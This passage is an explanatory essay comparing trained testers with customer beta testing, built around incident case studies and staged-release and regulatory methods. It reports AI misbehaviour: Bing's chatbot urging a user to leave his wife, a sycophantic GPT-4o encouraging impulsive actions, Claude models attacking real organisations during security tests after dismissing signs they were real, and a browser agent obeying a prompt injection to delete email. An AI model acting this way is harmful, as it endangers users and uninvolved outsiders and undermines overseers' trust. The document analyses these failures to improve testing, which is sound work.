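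Users' consent also doesn't cover the people they talk about. In Sharma's study, the distorted beliefs most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. A partner or colleague whom a user describes to Claude hasn't agreed to be part of a safety study, much as a cyclist next to a Tesla hasn't agreed to be part of a road test.

Privacy rules also restricted Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time. They could see a user ask Claude for permission to make everyday decisions, but couldn't check whether the same person had been more independent six months earlier. Someone who came to regret Claude's advice and said so in a new conversation would not have counted as regretting it.

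Outside researchers have even less data, because developers can't simply publish their customers' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. OpenAI suggests that chats people volunteer to share may underrepresent sensitive uses. If so, public data will be most limited on subjects such as relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found some of the highest rates of problems.

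## Case reports: failures that one group caught and another missed

Usage records can show how often a product fails, but we need detailed accounts of single failures to learn what its developer knew beforehand and why it went ahead anyway. In six well-documented cases between 2018 and 2026, companies had people testing their products and still missed a serious problem or discovered it late.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

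On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was a trained tester who had completed a course of at least three weeks and supervised the car on the same route 73 times. But she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. Six seconds before the crash, she looked down again for about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

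Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after it warned her that it was switching off.

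The car was a Volvo model that ordinary buyers got with a working emergency braking system. Uber disabled that system in its test car whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

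Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars the previous November, so no customers were testing the system. But its trained testers already knew about jaywalkers, a danger the software did not account for. They told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's fleet had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. The training course used motorised dummies to prepare testers for pedestrians who stepped into the road.

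Uber also had videos that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed them unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

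About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. On 13 March, five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, complained in an email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Miller sent the email to the head of the division, other executives and lawyers, Fortune (2018) reported. He also complained about the behaviour of some operators and proposed bringing back the second operator, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

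The records that Uber gave the NTSB list only 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have counted damage from manual driving, or minor damage that Uber did not record as a crash.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed the software to account for jaywalkers. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

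The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. It found nothing wrong with her experience or her knowledge of the system, so stricter recruitment might not have helped. The experiments on driver attention also give little reason to think a customer in her seat would have been more alert.

### The Windows update that deleted files, 2018

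Microsoft tests new versions of Windows with "Insiders", volunteers who install them early and report faults through an app. On 2 October 2018, it released an update to the public that deleted some people's documents and photos. Microsoft paused the release two days later.

The fault began with a fix for a minor annoyance. Windows lets people move a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive. After an update in April 2018, some who had done so complained that an extra, empty copy of the folder had appeared. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that the company wrote code to remove these empty copies. Combined with another change, the code deleted the original folder, along with any files people had left in it.

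Some Insiders had found the problem first. PC Gamer's *Microsoft thinks it fixed the file deletion bug in the October update* reports that the deletion was a known issue in an earlier test version and that Microsoft mistakenly thought it had fixed it. BetaNews' *Microsoft fixes Windows 10 October 2018 Update data deletion issues* also reports that Insiders had raised the problem, but the Microsoft statement it quotes is about the complaints of empty folders, not lost files.

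Microsoft's response suggests that the warnings were too few to stand out. The company let Insiders rate a problem's severity when reporting it, so that it could better monitor the most serious problems "even when feedback volume is low". Among the public, reports of lost files came from about one installation in 10,000, so even a large beta would have produced only a handful of reports, as with the frozen Firefox browsers. The public's reports stood out more, perhaps because people were losing files they needed.

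Microsoft also gave up a chance to catch the fault. The "Release Preview" group of Insiders is meant to try a nearly finished version before the public does, but Microsoft's release notes show that this group received the update on the same day as everyone else. After fixing the fault, Microsoft gave the new version to Insiders first and said it would study their results before releasing it more widely.

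The staged release limited the damage because, in the first two days, only people who clicked "check for updates" could get the new version. Microsoft offered to help people recover their files but could not guarantee success.

More volunteers might have produced more reports, but a trained tester could have found the fault with a few computers. Microsoft had written code to delete the old folders left behind when people moved them, so an obvious test was to move a folder, leave a file in the old one and install the update.

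### False braking in Tesla's beta, 2021

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of FSD Beta to a limited group of customers. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings or braking for no reason. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quotes online descriptions of the update, including "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

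A test driver could easily have missed the fault, even in a full day of driving, because it depended on how the car was started. While a parked Tesla is monitoring for intruders or on standby for its owner to summon it, one of its two computer chips can go into a low-power state. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that in the new version, the chips could fail to communicate properly when the car woke up. The software that processed the camera images then ran less consistently and could miscalculate the speed of other vehicles, which set off the warnings and the brakes.

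Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it, and on affected cars it either restored an older version or switched off collision warnings and emergency braking. Mahoney (2021) reported in *Tesla withdraws Full Self-Driving tech over software issue* that Musk publicly confirmed the rollback. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a fix. Staff tested it overnight, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday.

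On Tuesday, Tesla decided to issue a formal recall, which eventually covered 11,728 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries, but a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Switching off emergency braking also left some cars without that protection until the correction arrived.

Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been about this fault, one for every 300 cars. If 20 employees had driven cars with the new version and been no more likely than customers to encounter and report the fault, the chance of even one report from them would have been about 6%. Trained testers would presumably have been better at reporting it, but they would still have had to wake the car in the way that triggered the fault. Tesla does not describe the tests it ran before the release, so we can't tell whether its staff had tried this.

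The customers' reports were easier to recognise as a warning than those of the Windows Insiders because they arrived within two days of a release, described something alarming and came from owners who had all just installed the same software. Claims Journal (2021) quotes the American regulator as saying that Tesla uninstalled the version after receiving these reports. Trained staff explained the fault that customers had found, and the small first release limited the number of affected cars.

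### Bing's long conversations, 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. The chatbot used a language model from OpenAI. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted them, argued about obvious facts or claimed to have feelings. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. It declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

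Microsoft wrote in a blog post on 15 February that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company had expected people to use it mainly for searching and was surprised by how many used it for entertainment. It also reported that 71% of the ratings for the chatbot's answers were positive, but this figure did not help in finding the problem because most people asked a few questions and left satisfied.

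Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Testers who sampled 50 typical conversations would have had about a 40% chance of seeing at least one that long, and the chatbot might have behaved well in it.

A paid tester could have found out what happened after the fifteenth question by continuing to type, so Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, seems to have overstated the case when he told Roose that such things were impossible to discover in a laboratory. Roose was doing something close to red teaming, because he deliberately steered the chatbot towards the subject of hidden desires. The public contributed the idea of treating a search engine as a companion, or as an opponent to provoke.

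At least one warning came earlier. In November 2022, a user complained on a Microsoft support forum about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney, the code name that Bing's chatbot later revealed to users. Microsoft had been testing chatbots based on earlier models under that name in some countries, so the complaint may not have concerned the same fault. The known harm from the 2023 preview was mostly embarrassment and distress. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping after his conversation.

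### The flattering version of GPT-4o, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. Trained testers and customers had both tried the update before its release. Their signals conflicted, and OpenAI followed those from customers.

The update made the model more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, which they call "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the update.

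Some of the experts said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse. The company therefore had to weigh a vague objection against favourable numbers, and it released the update.

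The users' approval in the A/B tests was less independent than it looked, because the tests used the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had begun using as one of the signals for training the model. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows why an A/B test is a poor check for flattery. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of frank answers and 80% of flattering ones. The old model flatters in 10% of its answers, so its approval rate is 71%. Training on ratings raises the share of flattering answers to 50%, and approval rises to 75%. The A/B test would correctly show that users prefer the new model, but not that flattery caused the higher approval. Anthropic later found that users often rated potentially harmful conversations more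 highly, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from monitoring, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had acted on bad advice in the meantime.

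Customers' ratings helped cause the failure and then hide it, but their complaints later helped expose it. Someone may give a compliment a high rating, yet complain that the chatbot has changed after seeing it praise a terrible idea.

In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) writes that the biggest mistake was overruling the experts on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests. OpenAI also called its decision wrong, and promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to consider an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

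### Security tests that reached real companies, 2026

Hacking exercises other than AISI's with Mythos 5 have also affected real organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar exercises.

Irregular, an outside firm, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. AISI, by contrast, had connected the model deliberately.

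Anthropic discovered that its models had entered real systems during tests only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of the records of 141,006 test runs found six such cases, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions either.

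In the most damaging incident, a model obtained passwords and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it about an hour later. The outsiders affected in these incidents had never agreed to take part in a test.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its files. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally had software review only a sample of the records afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

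Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that it was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of what it believed.

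Customers would probably not have revealed this behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and the released models have safeguards that the testers had turned off. But its other pre-release tests had not shown that the models could behave this badly either. None had included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area.

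According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused its security tests and added software that blocks a model's attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to isolate the model by default, check the isolation before every test, confirm that each exercise has a solution and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. The company admits that a large security effort earlier in the year overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

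All four incidents involved exercises from the same outside firm, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them more as a problem with the supply of tests than as four separate model failures. A supply problem explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why some continued after seeing signs that their targets were real.

### Wrong testers or ignored warnings

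| Case | Warning the company already had | What exposed the failure | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A manager's email, operators' experience of jaywalkers, unwatched videos | The fatal crash | One death |
| Windows 10, 2018 | A few reports from beta users | Customers' reports within two days | Lost files |
| FSD Beta 10.3, 2021 | None known | Customers' reports by the next morning | None known |
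| Bing, 2023 | A complaint about an earlier chatbot | Preview users within days | Distress |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Expert testers' unease | Monitoring and user feedback within three days | Not measured |
| Claude security tests, 2026 | Unread records of the tests | A search up to seven months later | Intrusions into outside organisations |

Tesla's false braking is the clearest case of having the wrong people test a product. Owners left their cars in many different states overnight, which exposed a fault that staff had missed or not looked for. Bing's preview users also did something Microsoft had not planned for, although trained testers with broader instructions could have done it too. With Windows, Microsoft mistakenly relied on volunteers to notice a fault in code that deleted folders, when a trained tester could have checked for it directly.

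At Uber and OpenAI, people with relevant expertise had already raised concerns. Miller's email identified poor supervision and proposed a remedy, though Uber had only five days to act on it. OpenAI's testers had much less information and could not say what was wrong. Replacing either group with customers would not have helped. Uber needed someone to check on its operators, and OpenAI needed a rule for what to do when experts and users disagree.

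Anthropic's case was different because nobody had read the evidence, and Uber had a similar problem with its unwatched videos. Both companies had recorded their trained testing in detail, so their capture rate looked high, but a recorded failure counts as captured only if someone finds it. A developer can therefore lose the main advantage of controlled testing by not reviewing the results.

### What the cases cannot prove

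These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show which group misses more failures. When a trained tester finds a fault before release, the company usually fixes it without publishing a report. A beta user's complaint may also lead to a correction that is never made public.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Only about one in seven of the updates that worried them would be bad. Delaying all seven might still be worthwhile, since a week's delay is minor compared with giving millions of people harmful advice. But OpenAI has not published how often its experts had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can work out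 how well their unease predicted real faults.

The NTSB had Uber's recordings and interviewed its staff, but most of what we know about the other failures comes from the companies responsible. Those companies chose what to disclose and may not have understood the cause when they wrote their accounts, as Anthropic's change of explanation shows. A fairer comparison of customers and trained testers would require developers to record every warning from either group before anyone knows the outcome, and to count the false alarms.

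## How developers and regulators combine the two groups

Most developers use both groups, starting with trained testers because they can supervise them more closely. Regulators influence the order by deciding who may test a product in public and what its developer must show before customers get it.

### Staged release step by step

Before a staged release, the developer chooses the order of the groups, what to measure in each, and which results would lead it to enlarge the group, pause the release or withdraw the version. Employees often go first because it can easily ask them what happened. Volunteers may follow, and then a small share of ordinary customers. If the developer picks those customers at random, their failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all customers, which is rarely true of volunteers.

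A small group of users can miss rare faults. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one in 1,000. The developer also has to wait for the fault to occur and for someone to report it. OpenAI's staff took about two days to conclude that the flattering version of GPT-4o was a problem, so expanding that release to more users every few hours would have given little protection.

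Writing the rules down before launch helps because no one yet has a release to defend. A software company might decide to enlarge the group if crashes are no more common than in the old version, pause if they rise by a tenth, and withdraw the version if a single user loses files. Some releases expand on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, lets app makers expand a release over seven days, and it keeps growing unless someone stops it.

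### A budget for harm

In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) replace the fixed schedule with an algorithm that calculates the size of each group. The developer gives every user a score, such as the number of tasks completed without trouble. The harm from a new version is the total number of points its users lose compared with what they would have scored on the old one. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so the algorithm estimates the loss by comparing the new version's users with a control group that keeps the old version.

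The developer sets a budget, say 500 points, and a tolerance, say a 5% chance of exceeding the budget during the whole release. The algorithm divides the tolerance among the stages. With ten stages, each may have a probability Δ of exceeding the budget, where (1 − Δ)¹⁰ = 0.95, so Δ is about 0.51%.

At each stage, the algorithm looks for the largest group that keeps the risk below Δ. The following example uses the settings from one of Li and colleagues' simulations, in which 500 new users arrive at each stage and at most half may get the new version. Scores vary between users with a variance of 10. Before the release, the developer knows little about either version, so it gives each version's average score a variance of 100. For a group of m users, the total difference between the versions then has a standard deviation of √(200m² + 20m). The first term is large because a bad version hurts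 everyone in the group at once. In a normal distribution, the worst 0.51% of outcomes lie at least 2.57 standard deviations below the average, so the group must satisfy:

2.57 × √(200m² + 20m) ≤ 500

The largest whole number that fits is 13. The algorithm therefore gives the new version to 13 of the first 500 users, compares them with the other 487, and updates its estimates. Li and colleagues' formulas then give these sizes for the second group:

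| Average result for the first 13 users | Size of second group |
|---|---|
| 1 point better than the control group | 250 (the maximum) |
| No difference | 206 |
| 1 point worse | about 140 |
| 10 points worse | 27 |

The algorithm enlarges the group even when the new version looks worse, because the developer has used only a small part of the 500 points it agreed to spend. This makes sense if the engineers expect to improve the version along the way. Otherwise, someone still has to decide not to release a version this bad at all.

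Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases, and the algorithm exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of them, well within the 5% tolerance. It failed when the new version became steadily worse from one stage to the next, because it predicts each stage from the earlier ones. The team also compared it with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using group averages from the real release and simulated individuals. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule by judgement, and it roughly matched what the algorithm would have produced with a budget of 1,500 points, mostly reserved for the later stages.

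The method suits harms that are common enough to measure in a few hundred people and that stop when the developer restores the old version, such as slow pages or abandoned purchases. It works poorly for rare disasters. If a new version harms only one user in 100,000, but that user's loss is worth 100,000 points, the average harm is one point per user, as in the third row of the table. Over ten stages, at most 2,263 people would get the new version, and there would be about a 98% chance that none of them suffered the loss. In that case, the algorithm would detect no harm and keep enlarging the group.

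The developer would also have kept its promise, since a 2% chance of exceeding the harm budget is within the tolerance. The promise limits how often the developer exceeds the budget but not by how much, and a single disaster would do 200 times the harm the budget allows. If a million people then got the new version, about ten of them would suffer such a disaster. The budget covers only harm to users, so a car company using this method would have to add harm to cyclists.

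### What each stage is meant to reveal

Microsoft has its own staff try new builds of Windows before the volunteer Insiders do. Since 2020, it has divided the Insiders into channels according to how finished the software is. The Canary channel, added in 2023, was for changes deep in the system that need months of testing, and the Dev channel was for new features that might never reach the public. Beta users tried features planned for a particular release, and Release Preview let businesses check that their own programs still worked. When Microsoft releases an update to the public, it uses machine learning to pick the computers most likely to install it smoothly and blocks the update on machines with known conflicts. This protects customers, but the first failure rates from the public are probably lower than they would be across all computers.

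In San Francisco, Waymo began with trained specialists at the wheel, including on the first public rides. In March 2022, it started giving employees rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and it later offered these rides to the public. The specialists could show how often the software needed help. The employees' rides could reveal problems that arise only when nobody is at the wheel, such as a passenger being unable to get the car to move out of a driveway, and the company could easily question those passengers. Public riders add new destinations and habits. Since riders can't correct the car, Waymo has to be satisfied with how it drives before removing the specialist.

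Tesla tried its city-street software on staff, then sent it to a small group of owners in October 2020. A year later, it let other owners apply and admitted those with the highest safety scores, which it calculated from habits such as hard braking and following too closely. By November 2022, any North American buyer could have it. The faulty version of October 2021 had gone to fewer than 12,000 cars, but a recall of the beta in February 2023 covered about 363,000. Choosing careful drivers limited the harm in the early stages, but Tesla could not learn from their record how well the average buyer would supervise the software.

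After years of relying on customer driving, Tesla went back to about a dozen cars and paid observers for its robotaxis. It needed to find out whether the software could manage without a driver, which it could not learn from supervised miles.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes a limited preview of an AI agent that can click buttons and fill in forms in the user's web browser. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or email. In one test, the agent followed instructions in a malicious email to delete the user's messages, supposedly for security reasons. Anthropic's red team tried 123 such attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company then opened the agent to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan. It blocked some types of site, such as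 financial services, and made the agent ask before taking risky steps like buying something.

The red team measured how often an attack works once the agent encounters one. Anthropic needed a pilot with real users to learn which sites people visit, what they ask the agent to do and what new attacks appear. Suppose one session in 10,000 includes an attack (an invented figure). At a success rate of 11.2%, about one session in 89,000 would include a successful attack. If the 1,000 subscribers each had ten sessions a day, that would be about one successful attack every nine days, and the victim might not notice it. The pilot was therefore better suited to finding out how people use the agent than to measuring how often attacks succeed.

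In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to several dozen chosen organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted maintainers of important programs to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The preview mostly revealed faults in other companies' products. It could provide little evidence about misuse, because Anthropic had picked organisations with good reason not to misuse the model.

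### When a customer counts as a test driver

California has separate rules for testing self-driving cars and for selling driver assistance. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, a manufacturer testing an autonomous vehicle on public roads must use a driver who watches the system and can take over at once. The manufacturer must train its test drivers, who must be its employees, contractors or "designees". A maker of Level 2 driver assistance needs no testing permit, and its customers need no training.

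The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the testing rules applied to Tesla's beta. He distinguished between what a system can safely do now and what its developer hopes it will do. FSD could safely serve only as driver assistance, but its name and the word "beta" made clear that Tesla hoped to make it a self-driving system. Every self-driving prototype needs a supervisor while it is still unsafe, so if having a supervisor made a car exempt, California's rules for testing with a driver would apply to nobody.

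Smith then compared the owners with the test drivers described in the law. Tesla had selected the owners, which arguably made them its designees, and had told them to watch the road constantly and be ready to act. Musk had also explained why the company needed them: "It is impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA." Smith accepted that the owners were driving mainly to get somewhere, and in 2016 he had treated this as a reason to distinguish Tesla's Autopilot from Uber's test cars. By 2021, he thought Tesla's name for the product and its use of chosen testers outweighed that reason.

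Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that FSD was a Level 2 feature, and has since explained its argument more fully to European regulators. Tesla points out that the SAE levels describe how the maker intends to divide responsibility between driver and car, regardless of the car's technical abilities. Tesla intends the driver to supervise, so FSD is Level 2 even if it can cross a city by itself.

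Both sides rely on the same SAE document. Smith notes that, under a later version, a company can't classify a feature as driver assistance just because a driver has to supervise it during road tests. The two sides therefore disagree about whether to consider Tesla's intention for the product it sells today or for the product it is developing. Smith's argument about designees has weakened since Tesla went from picking its testers to letting anyone subscribe, but his argument about the company's aims has become stronger, because Tesla presents its customers' billions of miles as preparation for driving without a supervisor.

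SAE's voluntary guidance on road tests, J3018, recommends that companies train drivers and introduce them gradually to harder conditions before they supervise a prototype in traffic. It applies to prototypes of Level 3 and above, so it does not cover FSD's users if FSD is a Level 2 product. If FSD is a prototype of a higher-level system, a subscriber who has only read the manual has had far less training than J3018 recommends.

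California replaced its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can offer commercial service. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase with cars, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, and submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, speed, locations or weather conditions, and companies must report their mileage and events such as system failures and hard braking.

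The mileage requirement can identify a car that often needs help, but it provides little evidence about crashes. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a major collision is compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million miles, more than 100 times the rate for Tesla owners driving manually in North America. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The California DMV's announcement does not settle whether owners who supervise a Level 2 system are test drivers. But the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it can consider the maker's own demonstrations, reports from other agencies and the media when deciding which vehicles are autonomous. So a company can't count on the DMV accepting its label. Even so, Tesla still sells FSD to Californians as driver assistance.

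### China puts customer testing under official control

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed, killing three people. The driver had been using an assisted driving mode and took back the wheel seconds before the crash, after a warning about obstacles. In April, China's industry ministry called at least a dozen carmakers to a meeting. In a public statement, the ministry told them to be clearer about what their systems can do and not to exaggerate.

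The reported restrictions on customer testing went further. The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash*, a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed person with knowledge of the meeting as saying that officials told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was final. Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to such events. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), also based on media reports, says companies must get official approval before testing or updating software on cars that customers already own. The ministry's statement confirmed neither the ban on test events nor the approval requirement.

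The written rules are clearer and predate the crash. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains a notice that two Chinese authorities issued on 25 February 2025. A carmaker can send out a minor update after filing a record, but needs a permit if the update changes the car's main technical parameters or concerns autonomous driving. The carmaker must report a crash involving driver assistance within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Every quarter, it must also report how far customers drove with the system on and how often the system switched itself off because of a fault or after reaching its limits.

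Those quarterly reports would let a regulator calculate failure rates, unlike American federal crash reports, which leave out mileage. The notice also provides for further testing under the market regulator's guidance, after the maker has submitted a test plan and a risk assessment. A company waiting for a permit might leave a fault in place for longer, whereas Tesla withdrew its faulty beta within hours in 2021. But the Tesla fault had arrived in an update, and according to The Star, Chinese officials had come to see frequent updates as hasty fixes for defective products.

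### Trained drivers first in Europe

American customers tested FSD for years before European customers could buy it, mainly because the two legal systems check vehicles at different stages. The Dutch authority RDW explains that American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use, whereas a European authority has to approve a vehicle in advance. Tesla had asked European authorities for early access or pilot releases where possible, according to a company post quoted by ArenaEV. It ended up relying on its own trained drivers for evidence from Europe.

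RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of work. The authority spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, completed more than 1,000 test runs and checked how Tesla had collected and analysed its own data. That data covered 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD on, and RDW compared this with driving in recent Teslas without it. RDW granted approval on 10 April 2026 and required Tesla to submit its compulsory safety reports monthly instead of yearly.

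RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the crash record of Tesla's American customers, by far the largest body of evidence in its application, comes from a different product than the one Europeans get.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation, raises doubts about the review. Reporters read hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators and found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch examination less intensive, and had some success in setting the terms of the tests. Dutch staff often replied that the two sides shared goals. Five experts on regulating automated vehicles read the exchanges and were concerned about the impartiality of the Dutch authority, RDW, which replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and did not compromise its independence.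 Traffic safety researchers also objected that Tesla had compared its professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually, so the results mix the effects of the software and of driver training.

RDW reports that in the first months after approval, Dutch customers drove about 24 million kilometres in nearly 40,000 cars "without any relevant incidents". That is 13 times the distance in the trained drivers' data. European Tesla owners driving manually would have about four major collisions over that distance on average, with only a 1.4% chance of none. The customers' record would be good evidence for FSD if "relevant incidents" included every major collision, but RDW doesn't define the term. Customers may also have used FSD mostly on easier roads.

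A correction also followed use by customers. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reported that in November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the amount by which the car could exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The product that RDW had examined for a year and a half included the ability to exceed the limit.

Other countries could treat the Netherlands as the first stage of a release and wait for its results. ETSC asked them to do this in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). Some had already approved FSD by then. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, instead began assessing how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that Nordic regulators asked how it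 would handle moose, which can't be tested on Dutch roads. It is also unclear who would watch for trouble in later stages. ETSC reports that when a Swiss official asked whether RDW would analyse safety reports for countries that adopt its approval, RDW replied only that it would discuss any problems with the authorities there.

### People who never agreed to a test

An FSD subscriber can read the warnings, accept the risk and cancel if she changes her mind, but a cyclist beside her car has no such choice. Her consent also depends on understanding the product, and a Swedish official quoted by Reuters asked whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misled buyers. Users of the browser agent likewise choose to join the pilot, but the agent may read emails from people who have never heard of it.

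A company testing automated cars could not ask everyone the cars might pass for consent. Learner drivers also put cyclists and other strangers at risk in order to practice, without asking them. Most people accept this because public authorities decide who may learn, under what supervision, and what happens after a crash. A test of automated driving could meet the same standard if a body accountable to bystanders set its terms and had enough information to enforce them.

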